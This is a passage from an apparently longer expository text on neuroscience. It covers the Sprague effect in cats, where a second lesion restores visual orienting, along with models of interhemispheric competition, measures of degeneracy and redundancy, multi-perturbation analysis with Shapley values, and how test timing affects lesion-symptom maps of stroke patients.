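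The cat regains visual orienting, the ability to detect a stimulus and turn its eyes and head towards it. This requires information about where the stimulus is but not what it is, so its recovery does not show that the cat can recognise shapes on that side. The cat had never lost the movement itself, since cats with this kind of cortical damage still turn readily towards sounds and touches on the affected side, according to *Reversing Hemianopia by Multisensory Training Under Anesthesia*. The recovery may be incomplete, since *Effect of Eye Patching in Rehabilitation of Hemispatial Neglect* reports that Sprague's second operation only partially relieved the deficit.

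Some researchers call the original deficit hemianopia, or blindness in half the visual field, while others call it neglect. The two are hard to tell apart in an animal that does not respond.

### From rival colliculi to crossed inhibition

Sprague proposed that the two colliculi inhibit each other. Excitation from the right visual cortex normally offsets the left colliculus's inhibition of the right colliculus. Without that excitation, the right colliculus is too inhibited to turn the cat to the left. Removing the left colliculus or cutting the commissure relieves the inhibition. By this account, the right colliculus is in diaschisis after the cortical lesion. Recordings support that part of the explanation, because neurons in the deeper layers of the colliculus lose their visual responses after the lesion.

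The commissure also contains axons that come from other structures and only cross there. In 1989, Wallace, Rosenquist and Sprague found that orienting returns after cutting such axons in the rear half of the commissure. Inhibition from one colliculus to the other could not explain that recovery. They built on this finding in *Ibotenic acid lesions of the lateral substantia nigra restore visual orientation behavior* (1990).

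More than 40 groups of neurons send axons to the colliculus from the opposite side of the brain. To find which of these axons use the commissure, Wallace and colleagues injected a tracer into the same part of one colliculus in two cats, one intact and one with a cut commissure. Axons carry the tracer back to their cell bodies, so a group with many labelled cells in the intact cat and few in the other probably sends its axons through the commissure. In cats that had already lost the visual cortex on the other side, the researchers then destroyed the candidate groups with ibotenic acid, a toxin that spares axons passing through the area.

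Small lesions in one part of the substantia nigra pars reticulata, a midbrain structure that inhibits the colliculus, consistently restored orienting, but lesions of the other groups did not. The critical axons therefore seem to start in the substantia nigra on the side opposite the cortical lesion and cross to the weakened colliculus. This fits Sprague's original result, because removing a colliculus by suction also destroys axons in the commissure.

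The revised account has difficulties too, because large lesions of the substantia nigra did not restore orienting even when they included the critical zone. One possible explanation is that these lesions also released the colliculus on their own side from inhibition, making it a stronger competitor.

The substantia nigra on the same side as the cortical lesion presents a second difficulty. It strongly inhibits the weakened colliculus, so if relief from inhibition is enough, destroying it should also restore orienting. *Ibotenic acid lesions of the substantia nigra pars reticulata* (1997) reports that none of 23 cats recovered during 4 to 31 weeks of testing.

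Blocking inhibition within the weakened colliculus was a more direct test. *Disinhibition of the superior colliculus restores orienting to visual stimuli* (1997) describes injections of bicuculline, which blocks GABA-A receptors, in eight cats. Three of them oriented to stimuli in the blind half of the visual field for several hours. Neither the volume nor the acidity of the injection explained this recovery, which was distinct from the uncontrollable approach and avoidance movements that the drug caused in the first hour. Relieving inhibition can therefore be enough to restore orienting, but it failed in most of the cats. It also remains unclear why destroying the nearest source of inhibition never worked.

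Another experiment reversed the order of the lesions. In *Ibotenic acid lesions of the superior colliculus*, the researchers removed one colliculus by suction in four cats, which went blind in half of the visual field and recovered within four and a half weeks. In nine others, they killed the cells of one colliculus with a toxin that spared the crossing axons, and the blindness lasted 16.6 weeks on average. It might have lasted longer, but they ended the test by killing the cat or removing the visual cortex on the opposite side. When they removed that cortex, the cat immediately lost the other half of its visual field and recovered the half it had lost before.

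Like Sprague's cats, these cats ended up without a colliculus on one side and without visual cortex on the other, but they regained a different half of the visual field. The cells of the colliculus that normally serves that half were dead, so some other structure must have directed the turn. One candidate is the pedunculopontine region of the brainstem, where Durmer and Rosenquist made lesions in 2001 that also restored orienting in cats with cortical damage.

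### Cooling both sides

Experimenters can also produce the effect without destroying tissue. Payne, Lomber and colleagues (1996), in *Reversible visual hemineglect*, used cooling to identify a visual region in the rear half of the cat's middle suprasylvian cortex. When they cooled it on one side, cats neglected the opposite half of the visual field as severely as when they cooled one colliculus.

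In *Removal of two halves restores the whole*, Lomber and Payne (1996) then also cooled the matching region in the other hemisphere. The cats largely regained their responses to the neglected side, although they now had less working cortex. Cooling the second colliculus likewise relieved the neglect caused by cooling the first.

Relearning takes days, so it cannot explain how orienting returns in the few minutes that a cooling loop takes to cool the cortex. A solution the cat had learned while both sides were cold should also remain available when the experimenter rewarms the second site and keeps the first one cold, but rewarming returns the cat to the one-sided condition that produces neglect.

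Faster compensation is harder to exclude. Geeraerts and Vandenbussche found that the neglect caused by cooling one side disappeared within 40 minutes, even though the cooling continued. A cat might therefore improve during a long session even if the experimenter did not cool the second site.

Cats with permanent lesions avoid this problem because their deficit does not fade within a session. *Restoration of visual orienting into a cortically blind hemifield* describes two cats that had lost all the contiguous visual areas of one hemisphere. Cooling the suprasylvian region in the other hemisphere restored almost normal orienting throughout the blind half of the visual field. Cooling a neighbouring area did not, which rules out a general effect of cooling. In a third cat, cooling the opposite colliculus also restored orienting.

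In *Cancellation of visuoparietal lesion-induced spatial neglect*, Payne, Lomber and colleagues (2003) relieved neglect in cats with lesions of visuoparietal cortex by cooling the same region in the opposite hemisphere. They point out that severe neglect in people can look much like blindness. If cooling can restore orienting within minutes, an animal that appeared blind still had some of the circuits it needed to respond to what it saw.

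### A numerical model of competition

A simple model with invented numbers shows how a loss on both sides can do less harm than a loss on one. Let L and R be the activity of the left and right sides of the orienting system, and D_L and D_R the excitatory drive that each receives. Each side subtracts half of its activity from the other, and activity cannot fall below zero:

L = max(0, D_L − 0.5R)

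R = max(0, D_R − 0.5L)

The cat turns to the left if R is at least 3, and to the right if L is at least 3.

| Condition | Drive: left / right | Activity: left / right | Cat responds to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 12 / 12 | 8 / 8 | Both sides |
| Right cortex removed | 12 / 5 | 12 / 0 | Right side only |
| Right cortex removed, left side slightly cooled | 8 / 5 | 7.3 / 1.3 | Right side only |
| Right cortex removed, left side cooled further | 5 / 5 | 3.3 / 3.3 | Both sides |
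| Right cortex removed, left side removed | 0 / 5 | 0 / 5 | Left side only |
| Right cortex removed, inhibition between the sides cut | 12 / 5 | 12 / 5 | Both sides |

After the loss of the right cortex, the right side still receives a drive of 5, which would be enough by itself, but the left side, now unopposed, inhibits it by 6 and silences it. Reducing the left side's drive to 5 lets activity on both sides exceed 3, though neither side regains its original activity.

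With the right side's drive at 5, the cat responds to both sides only if the left side's drive is within a narrow range, between 4.75 and 5.5. Above that range the cat still neglects the left, and below it the cat neglects the right. In the cats with permanent lesions, recovery also depended closely on how much of the opposite cortex the experimenters cooled.

The inhibition could come from neurons in the substantia nigra rather than directly from the opposite colliculus, provided their output rises and falls with activity on their own side. But the model cannot reproduce the experiment that reversed the order of the lesions, because activity on a side whose cells are dead stays at zero however weak the other side becomes.

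Claus Hilgetag published a fuller model, based on midbrain connections, in *Spatial neglect and paradoxical lesion effects in the cat* (2000). For human neglect, the best-known account of this kind is Marcel Kinsbourne's model of rivalry between the hemispheres. In this model, as *Seeing without a Scene* describes it, damage to one hemisphere releases the other from inhibition, and the released hemisphere then suppresses the damaged one even more.

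*A frontal transcallosal inhibition loop mediates interhemispheric balance in visuospatial processing* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives direct evidence for such a circuit in mice. Neurons in the anterior cingulate area, part of the frontal cortex, send excitatory axons through the corpus callosum to the other hemisphere. There they strongly excite a class of inhibitory neurons, which suppress the neurons that project back. In brain slices, stimulating the callosal axons excited cells after about 3 milliseconds and inhibited them after about 5, a delay that fits the extra synapse.

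The mice turned a wheel to report whether a pattern had changed on their left or right. In 14 healthy mice, silencing the callosal neurons in one hemisphere impaired detection on the opposite side and improved it on the same side. In five mice, silencing only the ends of these neurons' axons in the other hemisphere changed behaviour by a similar amount. The improvement therefore came largely from relieving the other hemisphere of inhibition.

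In another group of mice, Wang and colleagues destroyed this area's excitatory neurons on one side, and the mice then failed to learn to detect changes on the opposite side. Activating the inhibitory neurons in the intact hemisphere significantly improved their detection on the affected side. As in Sprague's cats, an intervention that reduced activity in healthy tissue restored some of the lost function. In healthy mice, activating these inhibitory neurons on one side produced a bias, and activating them on both sides removed it, much as cooling one or both sides did in cats.

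### Patients with a second injury

*Unilateral spatial neglect recovery after sequential strokes* (Vuilleumier and colleagues, 1996) describes a patient whose first stroke, in the right parietal lobe, caused severe neglect of the left. The neglect abruptly disappeared after a second stroke damaged the left frontal eye field and surrounding cortex. This timing makes gradual recovery from the first stroke an unlikely explanation. The strokes did not damage matching areas of the two hemispheres, so if competition explains the recovery, it must involve wider networks for attention and eye movements.

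Weddell (2004), in *Subcortical modulation of spatial attention*, describes a man with a midbrain tumour. He began to neglect his left side after damage to the right frontal lobe, then responded to both sides again after clear signs of damage to the left superior colliculus appeared. This sequence closely resembles Sprague's experiment.

The man later developed lasting neglect of the right, after probable damage to the right colliculus as well. This is harder to explain, because in the numerical model weakening the right side should make him neglect the left. Weddell suggests that the thalamic reticular nucleus, which inhibits other parts of the thalamus, overcompensated for the loss by suppressing the left pulvinar, a thalamic region that receives signals from the colliculus. This may be correct, but it adds a second process to explain one patient, and his tumour makes the exact site of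 damage uncertain.

The human evidence that a second lesion can relieve neglect comes largely from single cases like these. Doctors are more likely to report a striking recovery after a second stroke than a decline, so such cases do not show how often the effect occurs. They are useful mainly because they agree with the controlled experiments in cats.

Narinder Kapur used the term "paradoxical functional facilitation" in a 1996 review of cases in which brain damage improved performance. The term covers more than the Sprague effect, because a first lesion may also make someone better than a healthy person at a particular task. Some group evidence supports this. *Facilitate Insight by Non-Invasive Brain Stimulation* cites a study by Reverberi and colleagues in which 82 per cent of patients with damage to the lateral frontal lobe solved a matchstick puzzle that only 43 per cent of healthy people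 solved. The patients may have been less constrained by assumptions about how such puzzles work. But no earlier deficit disappeared, so this does not confirm that a second injury can restore a lost function.

Researchers can use magnetic stimulation to test the rivalry model without relying on chance injuries. *Paradoxical Facilitation of Attention in Healthy Humans* (Fecteau, Pascual-Leone and Théoret, 2006) reviews studies in which briefly disrupting one side of a healthy brain improved attention. The model predicts this improvement because the disruption should release the other side from inhibition.

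Doctors have also tried to imitate the Sprague effect by covering one eye. Each eye projects mainly to the opposite colliculus, so patching the eye on the side of the stroke should weaken the colliculus on the other side. In *Testing the Sprague effect with unilateral eye patching*, Schenke set out to test whether patching improves attention to the affected side in patients with left- or right-hemisphere strokes. Researchers still dispute whether rivalry between the hemispheres is a good basis for treatment. If a patient's undamaged hemisphere supports the recovered function, suppressing that hemisphere could undo some of the recovery.

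### When an intact structure causes the deficit

Sprague's second operation shows that a cat can turn towards objects on its left without the visual cortex on the right, although the first operation alone might suggest that it needs that cortex. In Seghier and Price's notation, with L for the first lesion, M for the second and S for the symptom, (L ∧ ∼M) → S but (L ∧ M) → ∼S. The symptom requires both the damage on one side and a working structure on the other.

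The cortex still has a role, which may be partly permissive if it supplies excitation that the colliculus needs to overcome inhibition. Cats can still orient with either the suprasylvian region or the colliculus cooled on both sides, so Lomber and Payne's conclusion that both regions are essential for normal detection and orienting is too strong if applied to the ability itself. Cooling the second side largely reversed the profound neglect caused by cooling the first, and any remaining deficit is a better guide than that neglect to what the cooled areas contribute.

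A lesion map of these cats would correctly link cortical damage to the symptom, but it would not show that an intact structure helps to produce it. Finding that structure requires a second intervention. The same is true in language models, where some components suppress the output of others. Depending on its site, a second lesion can also worsen the deficit. *Using perturbations to identify the brain circuits underlying active vision* describes monkeys that lost primary visual cortex and, within a month or two, regained much of their ability to detect and look at spots of light. When Mohler and Wurtz damaged both this cortex and the superior colliculus on the same side, the monkeys became completely blind in the part of the visual field that both lesions affected. The colliculus had been supporting the remaining vision, so damaging it removed a substitute for the cortex rather than a source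 of inhibition.

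## Combined lesions, imaging and models of redundancy

Researchers who damage one area at a time can miss a function that two areas share, as primary visual cortex and the superior colliculus do in Mohler and Wurtz's monkeys. To find shared functions, they can damage several areas together, scan patients who perform normally despite their lesions, or study small circuits whose neurons they can identify and control.

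### Degeneracy, redundancy and the choice of output

Edelman and Gally (2001), in *Degeneracy and complexity in biological systems*, define degeneracy as the ability of structurally different elements to perform the same function or yield the same output. In the genetic code, for example, several codons can specify the same amino acid. Tononi, Sporns and Edelman (1999), in *Measures of degeneracy and redundancy in biological networks*, use "redundancy" only for identical elements that perform the same function. Structurally different elements may produce different outputs in another context, while identical ones should still behave alike.

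No two brain areas are identical, so by a strictly structural definition almost every backup in the brain is degenerate. Paclet and Duprat (2026), in *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy*, describe four neurons that send signals to a fifth. If any one of the four can make the fifth fire, the inputs count as redundant. If their synapses are weaker and unequal, so that only certain combinations make it fire, they count as degenerate. The four neurons are the same in both cases, so the label depends on whether synapses count as part of the structure. Paclet and Duprat avoid this problem by calling elements redundant if their effects on the output are interchangeable, and degenerate if they share some effects but also have distinct ones.

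Whether a component is necessary also depends on which output the researcher measures. Paclet and Duprat describe a simulated spinal circuit of 12 neurons that moves an elbow with two muscles. Without feedback from the tendons, the model could still make smooth movements, though over a smaller range and more slowly, but it never produced the three-part pattern of muscle activity typical of fast movements.

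### When either of two areas is enough

Suppose an animal can perform a task as long as either area A or area B is intact. An experimenter who measures each area's contribution by the deficit from lesioning it alone would give both areas a score of zero, even though lesioning both abolishes the behaviour.

The Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing a group's winnings among its members, gives a more sensible answer. Imagine a brain that has lost all n of the areas under study, and restore them one at a time. Each area receives credit for the change in performance when it returns, averaged over every possible order of return:

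φᵢ = (1/n!) × Σ [v(S and i) − v(S)]

Here φᵢ is the credit for area i, S is the set of areas restored before it, and v is performance with only the listed areas intact. The sum runs over all n! orders. In the either-or task, whichever of A and B is restored first raises performance from 0 to 1, and the other then adds nothing. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each receives half the credit.

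The table compares this task with one that requires both areas and with a simplified version of Lomber and Payne's cooling experiment in cats. In the cat experiment, A is the critical region in the left hemisphere, B is the matching region in the right, and performance is 1 if the cat responds to objects on its left.

| Areas still working | Either is enough | Both are needed | Cats, objects on the left |
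|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A only | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of A | ½ | ½ | −½ |
| Shapley value of B | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Interaction | −1 | +1 | +1 |

The negative value for the cats shows that the left hemisphere suppresses the response. But Shapley values alone cannot distinguish the either-or task from the task that requires both areas, because each area gets half the credit in both. The interaction, v(both) − v(A only) − v(B only) + v(neither), does distinguish them, because it is negative when the areas can replace each other and positive when each depends on the other.

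Multi-perturbation analysis applies this calculation to real lesions or inactivations. The experimenter measures performance after many combinations of damage and estimates each area's contribution from all the results. A complete analysis of n areas needs 2ⁿ combinations, because each area can be intact or damaged. Ten areas need 1,024 combinations, and twenty need more than a million. Experimenters can instead estimate the values from a random sample of orders, or test only single areas and pairs, which takes 210 lesion conditions for twenty areas. Testing only single areas and pairs would miss a function that any one of three areas can support, because the function survives any double lesion.

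Kaiser describes this limit in terms of the order of degeneracy, the smallest number of regions whose removal abolishes the function. The either-or task has order two, because either of two regions can support it. Patient data rarely include all the lesion combinations an analysis needs, since a stroke tends to damage neighbouring areas together.

### Measuring overlap with information theory

Tononi and colleagues measure how much the elements of a network overlap in their influence on its output. Their measures use entropy, H, which is the uncertainty about a variable's state in bits:

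H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

where p(x) is the probability of state x. The mutual information between a system X and its output O is the reduction in uncertainty about one that comes from knowing the other:

MI(X; O) = H(X) + H(O) − H(X, O)

where H(X, O) is the entropy of the two taken together. Mutual information is the same in both directions, so it cannot show whether X drives O, O drives X or something else drives both. Tononi and colleagues therefore inject random noise into chosen elements and measure how much information those elements then share with the output. They write the result as MIᴾ, with P for perturbation.

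In a system of n elements, xᵢ is a single element, Xₖ is a subset of k elements, and angle brackets mean an average over all subsets of that size. Redundancy R and degeneracy D are then

R(X; O) = Σᵢ MIᴾ(xᵢ; O) − MIᴾ(X; O)

D(X; O) = Σₖ [⟨MIᴾ(Xₖ; O)⟩ − (k/n) MIᴾ(X; O)], for k from 1 to n

R is high when the elements' separate contributions add up to more than the contribution of the whole, which means that they overlap. D is high when small subsets influence the output more than their share of the elements would suggest. Paclet and Duprat show that D can also be written in terms of overlap:

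D(X; O) = Σₖ [(k/n) R(X; O) − ⟨R(Xₖ; O)⟩]

In this form, D is high when the elements overlap a great deal in the system as a whole but much less within small groups. Two invented systems of three elements show the difference:

| Measure, in bits | Three copies | Three partly different elements |
|---|---|---|
| MIᴾ for one element | 1 | 2 |
| MIᴾ for two elements | 1 | 4 |
| MIᴾ for all three | 1 | 4 |
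| R for the whole system | 3 − 1 = 2 | 6 − 4 = 2 |
| R for a pair | 2 − 1 = 1 | 4 − 4 = 0 |
| D | ⅔ + ⅓ = 1 | ⅔ + 1⅓ = 2 |

The two systems are equally redundant, but the one on the right is twice as degenerate because any two of its elements make separate contributions. D is also positive for the copies, so a positive value alone does not distinguish degeneracy from duplication. With only two elements, D is always half of R, so the measures cannot distinguish them.

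A further difficulty is that the same circuit can give a negative or a positive R, depending on the state of the area that receives no noise. In the either-or task, let A and B each be 1 when active and 0 when silent, and let the noise set an area to 0 or 1 with equal probability. If B stays active while A varies, the output never changes, so MIᴾ for A is zero. The same is true of B if A stays active. When both vary, the output is 1 three-quarters of the time, and MIᴾ for the pair is 0.81 bits. R is therefore 0 + 0 − 0.81, or −0.81 bits. But if the area without noise is silent, the output matches the other area exactly, so MIᴾ for each area is 1 bit and R is 1 + 1 − 0.81, or 1.19 bits.

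Paclet and Duprat point out that R is redundancy minus synergy, where synergy is the information that appears only when several elements are considered together. R is therefore negative when synergy exceeds redundancy, and a value of zero may mean that there is neither or that they cancel out.

The measures can also score an irrelevant element as robust. *Degeneracy measures in biologically plausible random Boolean networks* (Kocaoglu and Alexander, 2022) simulated networks of ten nodes that switch on and off by fixed rules. Cutting connections increased the measured degeneracy, probably because an isolated node's constant output looks like that of a node that resists disturbance. When every node also flipped occasionally at random, measured degeneracy was lowest with all connections cut, as it should be.

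Computing D is as demanding as a complete lesion analysis. Albert, DasGupta and colleagues (2011), in *A New Computationally Efficient Measure of Topological Redundancy*, calculate that a network of 100 nodes can be divided into two groups in about 2¹⁰⁰ ways, or more than 10³⁰. They also object that R is a single number that does not identify the redundant elements. An experimenter planning a second lesion needs to know which area to remove, so lesion combinations and Shapley values are usually more useful.

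### Sufficient and necessary systems

Brain scans could reduce the number of lesion combinations worth testing. Price and Friston (2002) argue in *Degeneracy and cognitive anatomy* that neither scans of healthy people nor patients' deficits can reveal degeneracy by themselves. If a healthy person uses both areas A and B for a task, a scan shows that both are active but not whether one would be enough. A patient who has lost only A may perform normally, so a study of deficits would miss A's contribution.

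Lesion studies test whether a system is necessary for a task. Scanning people who can perform the task can help to find a sufficient system, though some of the active areas may contribute nothing. Price and Friston propose alternating between the two methods and scanning patients as well as healthy people. In the either-or example, researchers would first find A and B active in healthy people. They would then look for patients who have lost A but still perform well, and scan them during the task. If B is active, the surviving system that includes B may be sufficient. They would then predict that patients who have lost both A and B will fail.

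Scans of patients also need careful interpretation, because a region that shows little activity during one task may still work in another, as in Price's patient with dynamic diaschisis.

Johansen-Berg and colleagues' stroke experiment comes close to the last step of this approach, but it used magnetic stimulation instead of a second lesion. Disrupting premotor cortex slowed patients but not healthy people, so stimulation revealed the region's contribution only in people who had had a stroke. This does not establish that premotor cortex was sufficient before the stroke, because the patients could have come to depend on it during recovery.

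### Circuits in the crustacean stomach

Researchers can examine degeneracy in much more detail in the stomatogastric ganglion, a small group of neurons that controls the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters. Eve Marder and colleagues have studied two of its circuits, which produce the pyloric and gastric mill rhythms. *Brain’s Best Kept Secret* describes the pyloric circuit as a pacemaker of three electrically coupled neurons that inhibits six to nine follower neurons of two types.

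Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated about 20 million versions of the pyloric circuit. According to Paclet and Duprat, Prinz's team varied seven synaptic strengths and the properties of three classes of neuron, then checked each version against 15 criteria from biological recordings. About 2 per cent, or roughly 400,000 versions, met all the criteria. The strength of some synapses varied a hundredfold among these versions, although one synapse was consistently weak.

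Very different settings can therefore produce the same rhythm. But Prinz and colleagues ran each circuit under only one condition, so the simulation does not show whether the circuits that produced this rhythm would respond the same way to a disturbance.

Paclet and Duprat describe an experiment in which Powell and colleagues (2021) triggered the rhythm of the gastric mill circuit in crabs either by stimulating a neuron that projects to the circuit or by applying a peptide. The two methods engaged different neurons and mechanisms but produced similar rhythms. Applying a hormone affected the two rhythms differently, but input from a sensory neuron had similar effects on both.

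The researchers found that the hormone acted on the same current in the same neuron in both cases, so the different outcomes came from the mechanisms that generated the rhythms. They tested this with a dynamic clamp, a device that injects current into a neuron as if extra ion channels had opened.

The two mechanisms would have looked interchangeable if Powell and colleagues had tested only the sensory input. Paclet and Duprat conclude that degeneracy depends on the output and the perturbation as well as the circuit. A lesion is one such perturbation, and animals that perform equally well before surgery may respond differently to it. For instance, mice that plan licks in both hemispheres differ in how well they plan when one hemisphere is silenced.

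A circuit can also return to its usual output in a different internal state. Paclet and Duprat cite recordings in which high potassium or unusual temperatures disrupted activity in the crab ganglion before a rhythm close to the original returned. The neurons' conductances did not go back to their earlier values under normal conditions, and the ganglion responded differently to the next disturbance.

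### Testing degeneracy as an explanation

Edelman and Gally argue that degeneracy is found throughout biology, from genes to populations, which makes it a tempting explanation for any lesion that has no effect. If removing region A does nothing, an experimenter can say that region B compensated, and if removing both does nothing, that region C did, so no result could count against the explanation.

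The claim that a second area compensates for the loss of area A becomes testable when the experimenter names the second area in advance. Scans, recordings or patterns of connections can suggest a candidate, and Kaiser used connections to look for the substitute in kittens. If the candidate compensates for A, removing it should do little harm while A is intact but cause a deficit when A is missing. Silencing premotor cortex in both hemispheres of mice gave this kind of result, and ablating a language model's main and backup attention heads together may do the same.

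The table shows how the predictions differ from those of other explanations when an animal performs normally some time after losing A.

| Explanation | A removed, tested at once | B removed alone | A and B removed together |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B can each support the task | Normal | Normal | Fails |
| Only B ever supported the task | Normal | Fails | Fails |
| A normally supports the task, and B takes over with time | Fails, then recovers | Normal | Fails |
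| Neither area supports the task | Normal | Normal | Normal |

The double lesion alone does not distinguish the first three explanations. Removing only B identifies the case in which A never had the function. Testing soon after removing A helps to distinguish immediate backup from gradual takeover, unless diaschisis temporarily prevents B from doing the task.

A double lesion may also cause a deficit by disrupting downstream circuits, even if A and B have no function in common. As a control, the experimenter can remove an unrelated area of similar size and connectivity, once with A and once with B. A general effect of extensive damage is unlikely if only the loss of both A and B abolishes the behaviour, and less likely still if the animal can perform other tasks of similar difficulty.

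Lesions do not measure what A contributed while both areas were intact. In their 2006 analysis of robustness, Nihat Ay and David Krakauer measure a node's causal contribution separately from the effect of removing it. Removing a redundant area can change little even if the area contributes a lot, so a lesion may not distinguish it from an area that contributes nothing. In an animal, an experimenter could briefly alter A's activity without silencing it and check whether the behaviour changes with it. If it does, A can influence the behaviour, although an artificial signal may have effects that A's normal activity does not.

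Compensation also complicates genetic experiments. *Degeneracy in hippocampal physiology and plasticity* warns that researchers may misinterpret results from knockout animals, which lack a particular gene, because biological systems compensate continually. As with a lesion, it helps to know how the animal performed soon after the gene stopped working.

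## When stroke patients are tested in lesion-symptom mapping

Researchers can choose when to test a stroke patient, but not which part of the brain the stroke destroys. In *Lesion mapping in neuropsychological research*, Moore, Demeyere and colleagues (2023) value lesion-symptom mapping because it can identify regions necessary for a function. However, the regions it identifies can depend on when patients are tested.

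### How researchers make a lesion map

Researchers first outline each patient's lesion on a brain scan. They then use software to fit every brain, with its outlined lesion, to the shape of a standard brain, so that the same coordinates refer to roughly the same place in every patient. The standard brain consists of small cubes called voxels, often a millimetre across. At each voxel, the researchers compare patients whose lesion includes it with patients whose lesion spares it, for example with

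t = (mean score with damage − mean score without damage) / standard error of the difference

The further t is from zero, the harder it is to attribute the difference to chance. But researchers test so many voxels that some will have large t values by chance. If they tested 100,000 voxels and accepted any result with a probability below 0.05, about 5,000 would pass even if the damage had no effect on the scores.

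*Neuroimaging Correlates of Post‐Stroke Pain After Ischemic Stroke* addresses this problem with 10,000 permutations. In a typical permutation test, a computer reassigns the scores to patients at random, recalculates the whole map and records the largest t. A voxel in the real map counts as significant only if its t exceeds the largest value in 95 per cent of the shuffled maps. The analysis also required a minimum lesion overlap of 5 per cent and adjusted for lesion volume. Without that adjustment, a voxel might look important only because large strokes tend to include it and also cause more deficits.

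### Tissue that looks intact but does not work

Early testing detects deficits before the brain has had much time to reorganise, but some of those deficits come from tissue outside the lesion. *Methodological issues and controversies in research on cognitive disorders* lists several causes, including diaschisis, altered blood flow and pressure from swollen tissue. An ordinary lesion map treats each voxel as either damaged or healthy, so it attributes all these effects to the damaged tissue.

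Tissue near a blocked artery may receive enough blood to survive but too little to work. Argye Hillis and colleagues looked for such tissue with perfusion imaging, which measures blood flow. In 2001 they reported that low flow in Wernicke's area, a language region in the left hemisphere, predicted how severely patients with acute stroke had lost the meanings of words. If the dead tissue lay elsewhere, a map of it would link this deficit to the wrong region.

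Function can return when blood flow is restored. In 2011 Khurshid and colleagues linked restored blood flow in specific cortical areas to improvement in distinct forms of spatial neglect. Such recovery does not require relearning or takeover by another region. It also differs from recovery from diaschisis, in which reduced neuronal activity causes the low blood flow. *Distinct mechanisms and timing of language recovery after stroke* treats the return of blood flow, recovery from diaschisis, recovery from disconnection and reorganisation as separate processes. It describes five patients who had scans of brain structure, blood flow and brain activity, which is enough to illustrate the processes but not to estimate how common each is.

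Some researchers wait for the brain's regulation of its own blood flow to return to normal before they image stroke patients. *A behavioral analysis of spatial neglect and its recovery after stroke* describes 30 patients who joined an imaging study at least ten days after their stroke for this reason. Waiting reduces one source of error but also gives the brain time to compensate.

### Which scan to pair with which test

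Many researchers test patients long after the stroke for practical reasons. In *A hitchhiker's guide to lesion-behaviour mapping*, Bianca de Haan and Hans-Otto Karnath note that access to stroke units can be restricted and that acute patients are often too ill for thorough testing. Chronic patients are easier to study, but some have recovered from their initial deficit. They still have the lesion, so they count as evidence that the damaged region isn't needed for the tested function.

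Karnath and Johannes Rennig tested how much this affects the map by asking a question with a known answer. Movement of the arm depends on the corticospinal tract, the bundle of fibres that carries signals from the cortex to the spinal cord, so a valid map of arm weakness should identify it. They analysed 60 unselected stroke patients using the three usual pairings of scan and test:

| Scan | Test of arm movement | Did the map identify the tract? |
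|---|---|---|
| Acute | Acute | Yes |
| Acute | Chronic | Only without the patients who had recovered |
| Chronic | Chronic | Only without the patients who had recovered |

Patients who recover before testing can obscure the link between a lesion and its symptom. Suppose 30 patients have damage to the tract and all are weak in the first week, while 30 others have neither the damage nor the weakness. The rates of weakness in the two groups are then 100 per cent and zero. If 20 of the 30 weak patients recover within a year, the rates become 33 per cent and zero, and a voxel elsewhere may produce a stronger result by chance. Leaving out the 20 restores the original contrast, but researchers need an early test to know whom to leave out.

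Karnath and Rennig conclude that combining an acute scan with an acute test is the best way to find what a region does in a healthy brain, at least if researchers can't test the patients repeatedly. Their result is convincing for the corticospinal tract, but diaschisis could distort an acute map more for functions that rely on many connected regions, such as memory. A chronic map of all patients, including those who recovered, instead shows which damage the brain can't make up for, which is often what a patient wants to know.

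The timing of testing may matter less for language. Busby, Hillis and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing the brain–behaviour relationship in acute and chronic stroke aphasia*, found that similar but not identical regions were associated with aphasia, or loss of language, in the acute and chronic stages. Statistical models trained at one stage also predicted the severity of aphasia at the other almost as well as they did within a single stage, even though the lesions differed in size and location.

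### Acute and chronic maps of neglect

Karnath, Rennig and colleagues (2011), in *The anatomy underlying acute versus chronic spatial neglect*, had earlier made the first voxel-by-voxel comparison of acute and chronic deficits in the same people. Their 54 patients had right-hemisphere strokes. The researchers scanned them an average of 6.2 days after the stroke and tested them for neglect after 12.4 days and again after 491 days. Because the acute and chronic maps used the same early scans, any difference between the maps had to come from the patients' behaviour.

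About a third of the patients with acute neglect still had it at the second test. Damage to the superior and middle temporal gyri, two folds on the side of the temporal lobe, predicted neglect at both times. So did damage to the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, and to a bundle of long fibres between the occipital and frontal lobes. Damage to another bundle, the uncinate fasciculus, was associated only with chronic neglect. Karnath and colleagues infer that a patient with acute neglect whose stroke has spared these structures will probably recover.

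Patients with chronic neglect are a subset of those with acute neglect, so the same lesions contributed to both maps and some overlap was inevitable. The large overlap therefore does not show that timing is unimportant.

The choice of tests can also affect the map. Saj, Verdon and colleagues, in *‘The anatomy underlying acute versus chronic spatial neglect’ also depends on clinical tests*, followed 69 similar patients. With three tests like those of Karnath and colleagues, the acute map included large parts of the parietal and occipital lobes. With eight, the middle temporal gyrus became more prominent. Oddly, their eight-test map resembled Karnath's three-test map more closely than their own three-test map did. They suggest that combining many tests identifies the damage that patients with different kinds of neglect share.

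Definitions and samples may also explain why estimates of lasting neglect vary:

| Source | Patients | Failed tests needed for a diagnosis | Average time between tests | Still had neglect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnath and colleagues | 54 | 2 of 3 | About 16 months | About a third |
| Saj and colleagues | 69 | 2 of 8 | About 12 months | 17 of 31 |
| Röhrig and colleagues | 72 | 1 of 3 | About 19 months | 12 of 42 |

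The last row comes from *Predicting individual long-term prognosis of spatial neglect based on acute stroke patient data* (Röhrig, Wiesen and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether the chronic map of 2011 could predict outcomes. The best model combined the initial severity of neglect with the size and location of the damage inside the mapped region, and explained 66 per cent of the variation among patients with neglect. The amount of damage in that region predicts little by itself, since it averaged 6.7 millilitres in patients whose neglect persisted and 5.7 in those who recovered, with wide variation in both groups. The test was not fully independent, because data from 25 of the 72 patients were used to define the region.

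A larger study, *The Prognosis of Allocentric and Egocentric Neglect* (Chechlacz, Rotshtein and colleagues, 2012), found a clearer effect of timing in scans of 160 patients. Frontal damage was associated with neglect within three months of the stroke but not after nine months. This could be because other regions took over the lost function or because diaschisis resolved. There is some functional MRI evidence for diaschisis. Patients with neglect after right frontal damage had abnormal activity in undamaged attention areas, and their recovery correlated with the return of that activity to normal.

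### Language activity at three stages

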